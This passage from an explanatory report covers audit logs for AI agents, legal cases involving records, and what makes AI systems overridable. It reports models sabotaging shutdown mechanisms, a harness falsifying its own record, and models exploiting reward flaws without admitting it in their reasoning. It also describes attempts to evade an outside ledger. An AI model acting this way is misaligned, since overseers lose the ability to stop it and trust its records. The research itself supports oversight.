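An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start gets 4c for the first entry, which matches the log, but 5e for the second, where the log has a9. This mismatch reveals the change. If the culprit had also replaced a9 with 5e, the second entry would pass, but the third digest depends on the second, so the auditor would get d0 there instead of 17. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every digest from the altered entry to the end of the log, which takes a computer very little time and leaves no evidence in the log.

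A copy of the original last digest, 17, held by someone else would expose the rewrite. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions, therefore lets operators fetch the latest digest and save it in an outside store that nobody can overwrite. It also numbers the entries, so an auditor can tell a deleted entry from an edited one.

Outside copies also help detect deletions at the end of the log, which recomputing the chain can miss. In a test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the checks caught every altered field and forged signature tested, but missed the removal of the most recent entries because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. This contradicts the claim in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short. If the culprit in the example had deleted entries 2 and 3, the remaining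 log would have passed. This gap is serious because anyone who wants to hide an incident soon after it happens will find its entries at the end of the log.

Digital signatures address another weakness of hashes, which is that anyone can compute them. The software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits the log without the private key can't produce valid signatures for the new version. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above those that are only hash-chained because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. However, if the bank holds the key, it can rewrite its own log and sign it again. An outside copy of the digest protects the log from the bank as well.

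Hash chains are slow for checking single entries. To show that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the bank might have to hand over that entry and every later one, including other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With four entries, the software computes a digest for each, combines the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then combines those two into a single digest called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the bank supplies the entry, the digest of the fourth, and the combined digest of the first two. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with a copy published earlier. Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, about 20 digests are enough for a log of a million entries, and the applicant could verify her own entry without seeing anyone else's.

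Similar techniques let companies prove facts about their records to each other without exchanging logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes how a provider can publish a signed reference to an event with a few non-sensitive fields, such as the model version and a digest of the model file. A bank that uses the model can then check that its own records refer to the same version, while the provider keeps its training records private.

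Organisations sometimes have to erase personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may alter. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by storing sensitive content separately in encrypted form and computing the chain from digests of that content. Once the retention period ends, the software erases the content, keeps the entry and its digest, and logs the erasure as a new event. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent sent an email, but nobody can read the email.

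In each of these designs, intact records are evidence that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them, not that the entries were true.

### What the records cost

Nian and colleagues report that building these records adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, based on 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds in five per cent of calls and 23.1 milliseconds in one per cent. Few users would notice this, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

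The 8.3-millisecond figure comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which describes a firewall and audit layer for agents. The system intercepts each call before the tool runs, extracts the text, sends it to a checking service, looks for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. The figure therefore covers a complete checkpoint, and the hashing probably accounts for very little of it. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured the hash chain alone, in a different system, at 0.73 microseconds per entry, less than a thousandth of a millisecond. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the full set of security checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, mostly spent verifying signatures.

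None of these numbers includes the cost of storing full content for years or the time a call waits for a person's approval. The tests were also small. The 174-microsecond figure came from a single laptop, and nobody measured that system with thousands of agents running at once. Saving records reliably takes longer than hashing them. The software in *Governed MCP* would have to save to disk after every decision to keep its chain intact through a restart, which takes about a millisecond each time. The designers left this out, so a crash could erase the most recent entries, which are often the ones an investigator most needs.

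### Why a rerun may give a different answer

With language models, an investigator often cannot recover details missing from a log by running the model again, even when the log identifies the exact model and request and the operator has turned off deliberate randomness.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights. The model produced 80 different answers,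 and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Model servers process several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The probabilities for one customer's request therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. Usually this has no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output then continues from a different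 token.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix was slower than the standard software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix, which the company had made little effort to optimise.

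Even without the fix, a server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the bank cannot access the other customers' requests that its provider's server was processing at the time. Recording a seed, the number that starts a random process, does not solve the problem either. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

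A rerun that gives a different answer is not evidence that someone falsified the log. The reliable approach is to store the original output when the model produces it. Agents are harder to rerun because their tools return current data, and a customer's file, for example, may have changed since the original run. An investigator can give the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the tools again, which also prevents it from repeating actions such as sending an email.

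### Tracing an answer to training data

The last part of a trace leads back to the model's training data. A provider can record which version of a dataset went into which training run, but that leaves an investigator with billions of documents and no indication of which ones affected a given answer. Influence functions are one way to estimate this, using the mathematics of training to find the examples that most affected an output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider this method far too computationally demanding for models trained on trillions of tokens.

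OLMoTrace looks for passages in a model's training data that match the wording of its answer exactly. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developers have published all of the training data. For one of the models, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for any part of an answer, the tool finds where that text would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side.

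Many of the matches between an answer and the training data are trivial, so the tool keeps only the longest and most unusual ones, roughly one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how similar their vocabulary is to that of the whole conversation. The process took about 4.5 seconds for each of 98 real conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens. In one example, a sentence about the Space Needle being built for the 1962 World's Fair appears word for word in the training data, and a user can open the source to judge its reliability.

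Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model might have produced the same sentence without a given document, because many others contained the same fact, and the document itself may be wrong.

The absence of a match proves little either, since renaming the variables in copied code can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

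Matches also tend to be scarce in the decision, the part of an answer that matters most for accountability. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's moral judgements and found that little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. A decision may be just a word or two, which leaves little text to match. The bank's credit score is just a number, and only the provider's own records link it to the training data.

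## What records can prove and what they cannot

A log can pass every test for tampering and still leave a forum unable to decide anything. In *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, Nian and colleagues write out the verdict that an audit of an AI agent should produce:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the disputed action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule, r is the responsible person or component, and σ is whatever protects the records from alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the records, and the paper calls these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

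| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a first attempt that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that called a service but not the one that delegated the task |
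| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Staff can edit it without leaving a sign |

A log can fail on any one dimension and do well on the others, so Nian and colleagues propose separate measures, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each action. An auditor sets a minimum for each measure, but the paper gives no guidance on how high the minimums should be. Nian and colleagues have also not yet fully audited a single working system on all five dimensions.

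The earlier result about missing fields concerns policy checkability. In the paper's notation it is π(L) = ⊥, meaning that the rule π is undecidable from the log L. A bank whose software has no field for approvals would need to add one before the agent acts, because nobody can fill it in truthfully for old entries unless the information survives somewhere else.

The result covers only rules that a machine can check from fields. It excludes rules such as "Disclose nothing that could identify the customer", because applying them takes judgement about what a reader could work out. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

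Investigators can sometimes recover a little of the information missing from a log. One method slightly biases each agent's choice of words so that somebody with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identities, its accuracy in identifying the agent was only 21 to 24 per cent, compared with at most 4 per cent for rival methods. The method cannot show whether an agent followed a rule, and it cannot repair an altered record.

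### One claim in five states of evidence

Organisations tend to make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines this claim using records invented for teaching. A firm's agent reads one folder, summarises the documents and emails them. The agent writes its own log. An authorisation server records each permission it issues, called a grant, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm, with a digest of each attachment.

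The original claim specifies no rule, period or records, so nobody can check it. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's digest before the email goes out. The new claim is weaker because it doesn't cover emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in a single step.

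The auditor fixes the decision rule before looking at any records. One established violation contradicts the claim. The claim is supported if the records can be shown to include every email it covers and each of those emails complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

If the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March.

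With all three logs, the auditor can determine whether an individual email complied. For an email labelled tx-19, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved a grant for that recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered a matching email four seconds later. The three separately written records are consistent and show that this email complied. The claim for the whole month remains unsupported until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

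Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under a user's account, but the server's log has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, the email violated P-7, which contradicts the claim. The firm's original sentence may still be true if a person clicked "confirm", but the only record of that click comes from the agent's own interface. Zhao proves that when only the audited party records an approval, no sound rule can find the claim supported. A policy that accepted clicks would therefore have left the claim undecidable at best.

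The agent's log for tx-31 records no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable, and reporting it as a violation would be a mistake. The lost log is a separate finding against the firm's record-keeping. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a question. Courts sometimes resolve this by presuming against whoever lost or withheld the evidence.

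In the last state, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have been using the account. Investigators need another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email, to tell which.

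### Integrity and completeness

Financial auditors ask separately whether the events recorded in a company's books happened and whether the books record every event. Signatures and hash chains protect the integrity of existing entries, but protecting those entries cannot establish completeness, which means that nothing is missing.

Zhao compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends a third email without a grant and never logs it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, and its signatures verify in both, so an auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Giving an outsider a copy of the latest digest would expose a later deletion but not this omission,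 because the third email never entered the chain.

The gateway's record distinguishes the two histories only if the gateway is accurate, outside the control of the team under audit, and impossible to bypass. If a firm's agent developers also administered the mail gateway, its log would not be independent evidence, because the same team would control both logs.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same point on working software. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and records what happened. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 false records, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed every one.

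Records can have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts it for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent exactly as released and found that the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing rejected replies, either for this reason or because a call contained an invalid argument, though every record looked orderly. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

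Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record when checking for alterations. In one test, researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models whether each copy had been altered. The model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, taking the majority of three for each copy, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

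The outside ledger works because a harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, whatever it writes in its own record. One part of the ledger records the traffic to and from the model, and another records every process started and file changed. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger is an omission, and anything only in the harness's record is an addition or a rewrite. On a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, it flagged only SWE-agent's real omissions and raised no false alarms.

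The researchers also tried to defeat it. An AI model that knew the rules found that it could copy a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 such attempts succeeded until a one-line fix blocked them. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the false result also entered the ledger's record of model traffic. The other half of the ledger had stored the test program's own failure signal, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

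Whoever operates the ledger could still alter it. Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, which the operator could not change, and every copy matched exactly. The calls came from coding tasks that took seven minutes or less and ran in a sealed environment with one monitored exit. A bank's agent that uses a dozen outside services would be harder to enclose.

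### Understanding and reasons

Three records showed that a user approved tx-19, but none of them could show what that user understood. A firm could also log whether the approver opened the attachment and how long she looked at it, which would be evidence of attention. She might still have misread the document or assumed that a colleague had checked it. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records cannot establish what the approver understood or intended. A forum would have to question her, and she may remember the approval poorly and have reason to describe it favourably.

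Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an organisation can store that text, but it may leave out what actually determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

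The same researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the exploit in its reasoning in under 2 per cent of cases. An investigator who searched that reasoning for an admission would rarely have found one.

Both experiments may understate how useful written reasoning is for harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Google DeepMind researchers argued later in 2025 that when a task requires intermediate steps, the model has to write them down, and hiding them becomes much harder. On that view, stored reasoning is better evidence of how an agent carried out a complicated fraud than of whether an applicant's surname affected her credit rating.

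In 2026, Dai and colleagues measured how well models describe the evidence behind their own answers. Three AI readers had to quote the passages they relied on and label whether each had support beyond the agent's own words. A mechanical check then identified who had written each passage. The models overstated the share with such support by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points, and between 4 and 15 per cent of their quotations did not appear in the material. These results cover only the evidence the models stated, not the hidden causes of their answers, but they are a reason not to settle a dispute by asking a model to explain the log.

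If the bank's scoring system wrote that it refused an applicant because of her debts, the log would prove only that the system wrote this. To find out whether the debts caused the refusal, the bank would have to rerun the application with only the debts changed and see whether the result changed. If the system can give different answers to the same application, the bank would have to repeat the test.

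### Records held by an interested party

The organisation under scrutiny usually holds the records, and the other side has to ask for them. Benavides v. Tesla shows how much can go wrong when it does.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a feature that controls steering and speed, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car's computer assembled a "snapshot" of crash data that Tesla could use to make a video of what the car detected and planned to do. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened to the snapshot.

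The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced camera footage and some logs but said it had no snapshot. Its systems normally index snapshots by two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then accepted that it had held the data from the start.

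Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the expert who found the file was a hacker, who needed only minutes with a copy of the computer's contents. The local copy of the file was marked for deletion, which was standard practice after an upload. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably also taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

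The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence, and asked for judgment without a trial. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused. She found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld anything, but called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and evaluating the snapshot. The case shows that a company can search its own servers carelessly, sincerely report that a record does not exist, and be wrong for more than a year. This may be more common than a cover-up. The truth came out because the police, rather than Tesla, had custody of a second copy, which Tesla's software had also written.

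Both sides accepted the recovered data but drew opposite conclusions about who was responsible. In the video shown to the jury, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At the reported crash speed of about 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the driver, who had looked away to retrieve a dropped phone, would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

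In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and reports that the Chamber, a business group, filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict. It is uncertain how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant, but an unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect.

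Tesla's snapshot was accurate, but the company failed to produce it. The British Post Office relied for years on records that were unreliable. Its branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that contained no AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, liable for it. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, which the subpostmasters had little means of getting.

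A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Under an older version of Horizon, some of those insertions could look as though somebody in the branch had made them. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) stresses the court's criticism of how the Post Office had presented its case. Its authors are barristers who acted for the subpostmasters, so they are not neutral, but the court did rule in their clients' favour.

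Fujitsu kept a separate audit store of transactions, and the Post Office could request data from it but subpostmasters could not. The organisation that was bringing the prosecutions and denying the fault therefore had access to the evidence most likely to reveal it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes people who went to prison, became bankrupt or lost their homes, and at least seven who died by suicide.

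Hash-chaining Horizon's records would not have protected the subpostmasters. A false shortfall calculated by faulty software would have entered the chain like any other entry and passed verification. Hash-chaining might have revealed some later edits, but an engineer who used the normal software to insert a transaction would have created a new valid entry. The subpostmasters needed an independent record of the cash and transactions in their branches, and a right to see the audit data.

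### The cost in privacy

The obvious response to these failures is to record everything and keep it, and one court came close to ordering this. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that users' deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so people who had been told that their conversations would disappear had them stored indefinitely for a lawsuit they had no part in. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts specified zero data retention.

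OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a separate sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

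The publishers' concern was reasonable, since a company that deletes its logs on schedule can delete evidence against it. But removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user described her illness, employer and street. A store of private conversations also attracts thieves, and other litigants can ask for it once they know it exists. By contrast, European data protection law requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. Nian and colleagues accept that full audit logs can conflict with this principle. They suggest redaction, restricted access and storing digests in place of content, but do not show which of these would leave records good enough for an audit.

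Independent records make the problem worse because they are copies. The ledger that Dai and colleagues built needs slightly more space than the records it checks, and nearly three times as much in the form they stored. Their check on the ledger's operator worked because the model provider had kept full records of all 708 calls. A bank that arranges for its provider to keep nothing protects its customers' data but loses the records needed for such a check.

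Some disputes can be settled with very little data. To check whether a person approved each email in March, Zhao's auditor needs the recipient, the time, the attachment's digest and the grant, but not the messages. Zhao recommends limiting the second record to the fields that the decision rule uses. Those fields would not be enough for the bank customer whose salary appeared in somebody else's email, because proving what the agent disclosed requires the email's text. If the bank stored such text separately from the log, as *aiAuthZ* proposes, it could erase the text after the complaints period and keep the approval record for longer. A customer who discovered the leak after the text was erased could still prove that the email was sent and who approved it, but would have to find the contents elsewhere, most likely from the recipient.

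## What it means for an AI system to be overridable

An AI system is overridable if people can reject, change, stop or reverse what it does while it still matters. The time limit is essential because people can switch off almost any machine eventually. Complete records of the email that leaked a customer's salary would show who approved it, but they would not have let anyone stop it.

### Forms of override

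An override can apply to one output, one action or the whole system, and it can come before, during or after the event. The bank's scoring software and email agent provide an example of each combination.

| Object | Before: approval | During: intervention | After: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | An officer must accept a score before the bank acts on it | An officer corrects a wrong salary figure while the application is open | The bank replaces a refusal with an approval |
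| One action | A manager approves the agent's email | An officer cancels the email while it waits in the outbox | The bank asks the recipient to delete the email |
| The whole system | A manager declines to put a new version into use | A manager switches the agent off | The bank restores the old version and reviews every refusal the new one caused |

One form of override often can't replace another. Switching off the scoring software prevents further refusals but doesn't give the applicant her loan. Approving her loan helps her but leaves the fault in place for the next applicant. Asking a stranger to delete an email barely reverses sending it, so the bank has to rely on approving emails beforehand or delaying them in the outbox.

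*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) mainly addresses intervention during use, which it defines as a temporary change after which the system resumes its normal work. This excludes emergency stops, which end a process and require a restart, and reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Herrmann's example is the automatic brake in trucks, which can trigger needlessly when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake for a set time, and signalled when it was active again, would remove the risk of forgetting.

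Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. For a loan, the lowest level would be putting a decision on hold, and the next would be changing it. The middle two levels would be altering a threshold for this case only and altering it as an experiment. The two highest are changing the rule for certain future cases, and doing so while watching for side effects on connected decisions. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan, not from observation, and he found only isolated examples of such controls in existing products, such as the party mode on a heating system. He considers only temporary changes, which suits designers but is too narrow for accountability, since a court may want a refusal reversed permanently or a system withdrawn.

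### Oversight, contestability, reversibility and corrigibility

Overridability is a property of a system that makes part of the activity of human oversight possible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this activity into layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist corrects one report in real time, while a clinical lead who sees the same error in many reports suspends the AI for the conditions affected. If a hospital could switch off its AI but gave nobody the job of watching it, the system would be overridable but would have no oversight.

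Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, adds that some stops involve no human, as when a machine halts itself and only then calls a person. Such a stop is a valuable safeguard, but it isn't an override, because nobody exercises a power to stop the machine.

Contestability is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. The loan applicant may have this ability even though she can't change the bank's decision herself. A bank could provide either contestability or overridability without the other. Its staff might be able to correct any refusal while applicants have no way to reach them, or it might run a complaints desk whose staff can't change decisions. The applicant needs contestability to get her case reviewed, and overridability so that the reviewer can change the decision.

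Reversibility concerns whether a system's effects can be undone. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even if operators halted the agent at once, the plants could take days to recover. The system would be overridable in the sense that a person could stop it, but its effects could not be reversed soon enough to help people without water.

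Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, is the most technical of these ideas. Continuing to run is useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal effectively has some reason to avoid being switched off. Perez reviews research showing that a system trained through rewards can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them. The research also shows that no finite penalty for disobeying a stop command is always enough, because a large enough reward for the task could outweigh it. The designer would have to rank the command above every other objective.

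In experiments covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. They did so even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown in about 16 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use.

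A system can be overridable even if the model inside it is not corrigible. As Perez points out, a model that tries to send an email only produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the account sends it. An administrator who revokes the program's password stops the email whatever the model writes, provided that the model can't get the password back. Conversely, a model may accept correction too readily. Only authorised people should be able to override a system, but Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

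### What a real power to override requires

An off switch gives a person real power only if it works and she has the authority to use it, knows that something is wrong, has enough time and skill, and is willing to act. Three recent frameworks cover most of these conditions under different names.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes effective oversight in terms of the overseer. An effective overseer has causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and what to do), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). The paper also uses the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. On this account, the conditions for an effective override are nearly the same as the conditions for fairly holding somebody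 responsible for not using it.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who did. This shows that people's sense of their own position matches the philosophical account, but it does not show that the account is correct.

Perez starts from the institution. His four dimensions are:

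- technical affordances, or what people can stop, where, how quickly and with what risk of further harm;
- interruption authority, or who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection;
- epistemic triggers, or what evidence is enough to justify a stop;
- epistemic standing, or whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Perez |
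|---|---|---|---|
| Working mechanism | Causal power | Intervention feasibility | Technical affordances |
| Authority | Causal power | Oversight capability | Interruption authority |
| Knowledge | Epistemic access | Information that is available, noticed and correctly interpreted | Epistemic triggers and standing |
| Time | A limit on knowledge and causal power | Part of information availability and feasibility | Technical affordances |
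| Skill | Outside the definition, but supports it | Oversight capability | Epistemic standing |
| Willingness | Fitting intentions | Oversight capability | No dimension of its own |

The biggest difference concerns knowledge. For Sterz and colleagues, it is enough that the overseer knows about the risk and how to reduce it. Perez also considers whether the rules let the overseer act on that knowledge. Under a California rule for oil refineries, which followed a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, any employee may recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Any other employee who smells gas knows about the danger but isn't allowed to shut the unit down alone. In another of Perez's imagined cases, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account on the system.

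Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that seem to influence a system but don't, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a review form that nobody reads. A control can also do less than people expect. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

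Authority and mechanism can also fail separately. Perez used two AI models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and judge what had been missing when nobody stopped the system. The models most often identified a lack of legal authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and a lack of technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents. These are the models' guesses about what might have happened, so they only suggest a pattern. Authority over agents is also often split among the developer, the deployer and the company that runs the servers, each of which can stop only part of the system.

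The frameworks disagree most openly about skill. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their definition because it works through the other conditions, by helping an overseer notice more and use the controls better. Gaube and colleagues list it as part of the capacity to act. The second approach is more useful in practice, since an employer can test an overseer's skill more easily than her "epistemic access".

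Willingness to override an AI system depends partly on the employer. Herrmann argues that many employees will reject an AI result only if their organisation protects them when they do. Even accountability can discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who has to report every override may let a wrong output stand if they can't think of a good explanation. Self-control falls between skill and willingness. Someone who wants to do the job well may still find their mind wandering after watching a fleet of driverless cars for hours without incident.

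### The time condition

An override is in time only if

t(detect) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(halt) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) is the time from the start of the fault to the point at which an override can no longer prevent the harm. The other terms are the times people take to notice the fault, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. "Halt" covers any response, including reversing a refusal or steering round an obstacle. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the condition.

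| | Detect | Understand | Decide | Halt | Total | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong loan refusal | 5 days | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 9 days | 14 days |
| Car handing back control | 1 s | 4 s | 1 s | 2 s | 8 s | 10 s |
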